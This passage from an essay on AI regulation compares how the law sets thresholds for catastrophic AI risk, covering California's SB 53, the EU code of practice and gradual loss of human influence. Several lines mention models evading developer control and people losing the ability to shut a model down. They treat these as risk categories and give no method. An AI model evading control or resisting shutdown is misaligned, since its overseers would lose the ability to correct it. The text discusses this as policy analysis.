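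The more a law forbids or demands, the more evidence it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the burden is heavy. This is a serious objection to banning a technology because of an unexplained 10% estimate of extinction risk, but a much weaker one to making companies test their systems and report accidents. Even a ban would not require proof that a takeover would kill everyone, since killing a million people would be reason enough to prevent it.

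Existing rules set their thresholds far below extinction. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

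- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

Extinction would kill about 166 million times as many people as the 50 specified in the law. Lawmakers therefore needed to believe only that a model could contribute to a much smaller disaster, and did not have to decide whether anyone would survive an AI takeover. Xing's chain of physical evidence is easier to supply for the smaller disaster.

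The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four kinds of risk for the makers of the most capable models to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets no minimum number of deaths for any of them, and it describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company that signs the code therefore has to consider this danger even if nobody would die.

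California's rules count only the harm from a single incident, so they would probably not cover the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which no single event causes the harm. The European definition could cover part of it, if people became unable to correct a particular model. Neither would clearly apply to an economy in which every system obeyed its owner and people still lost influence.
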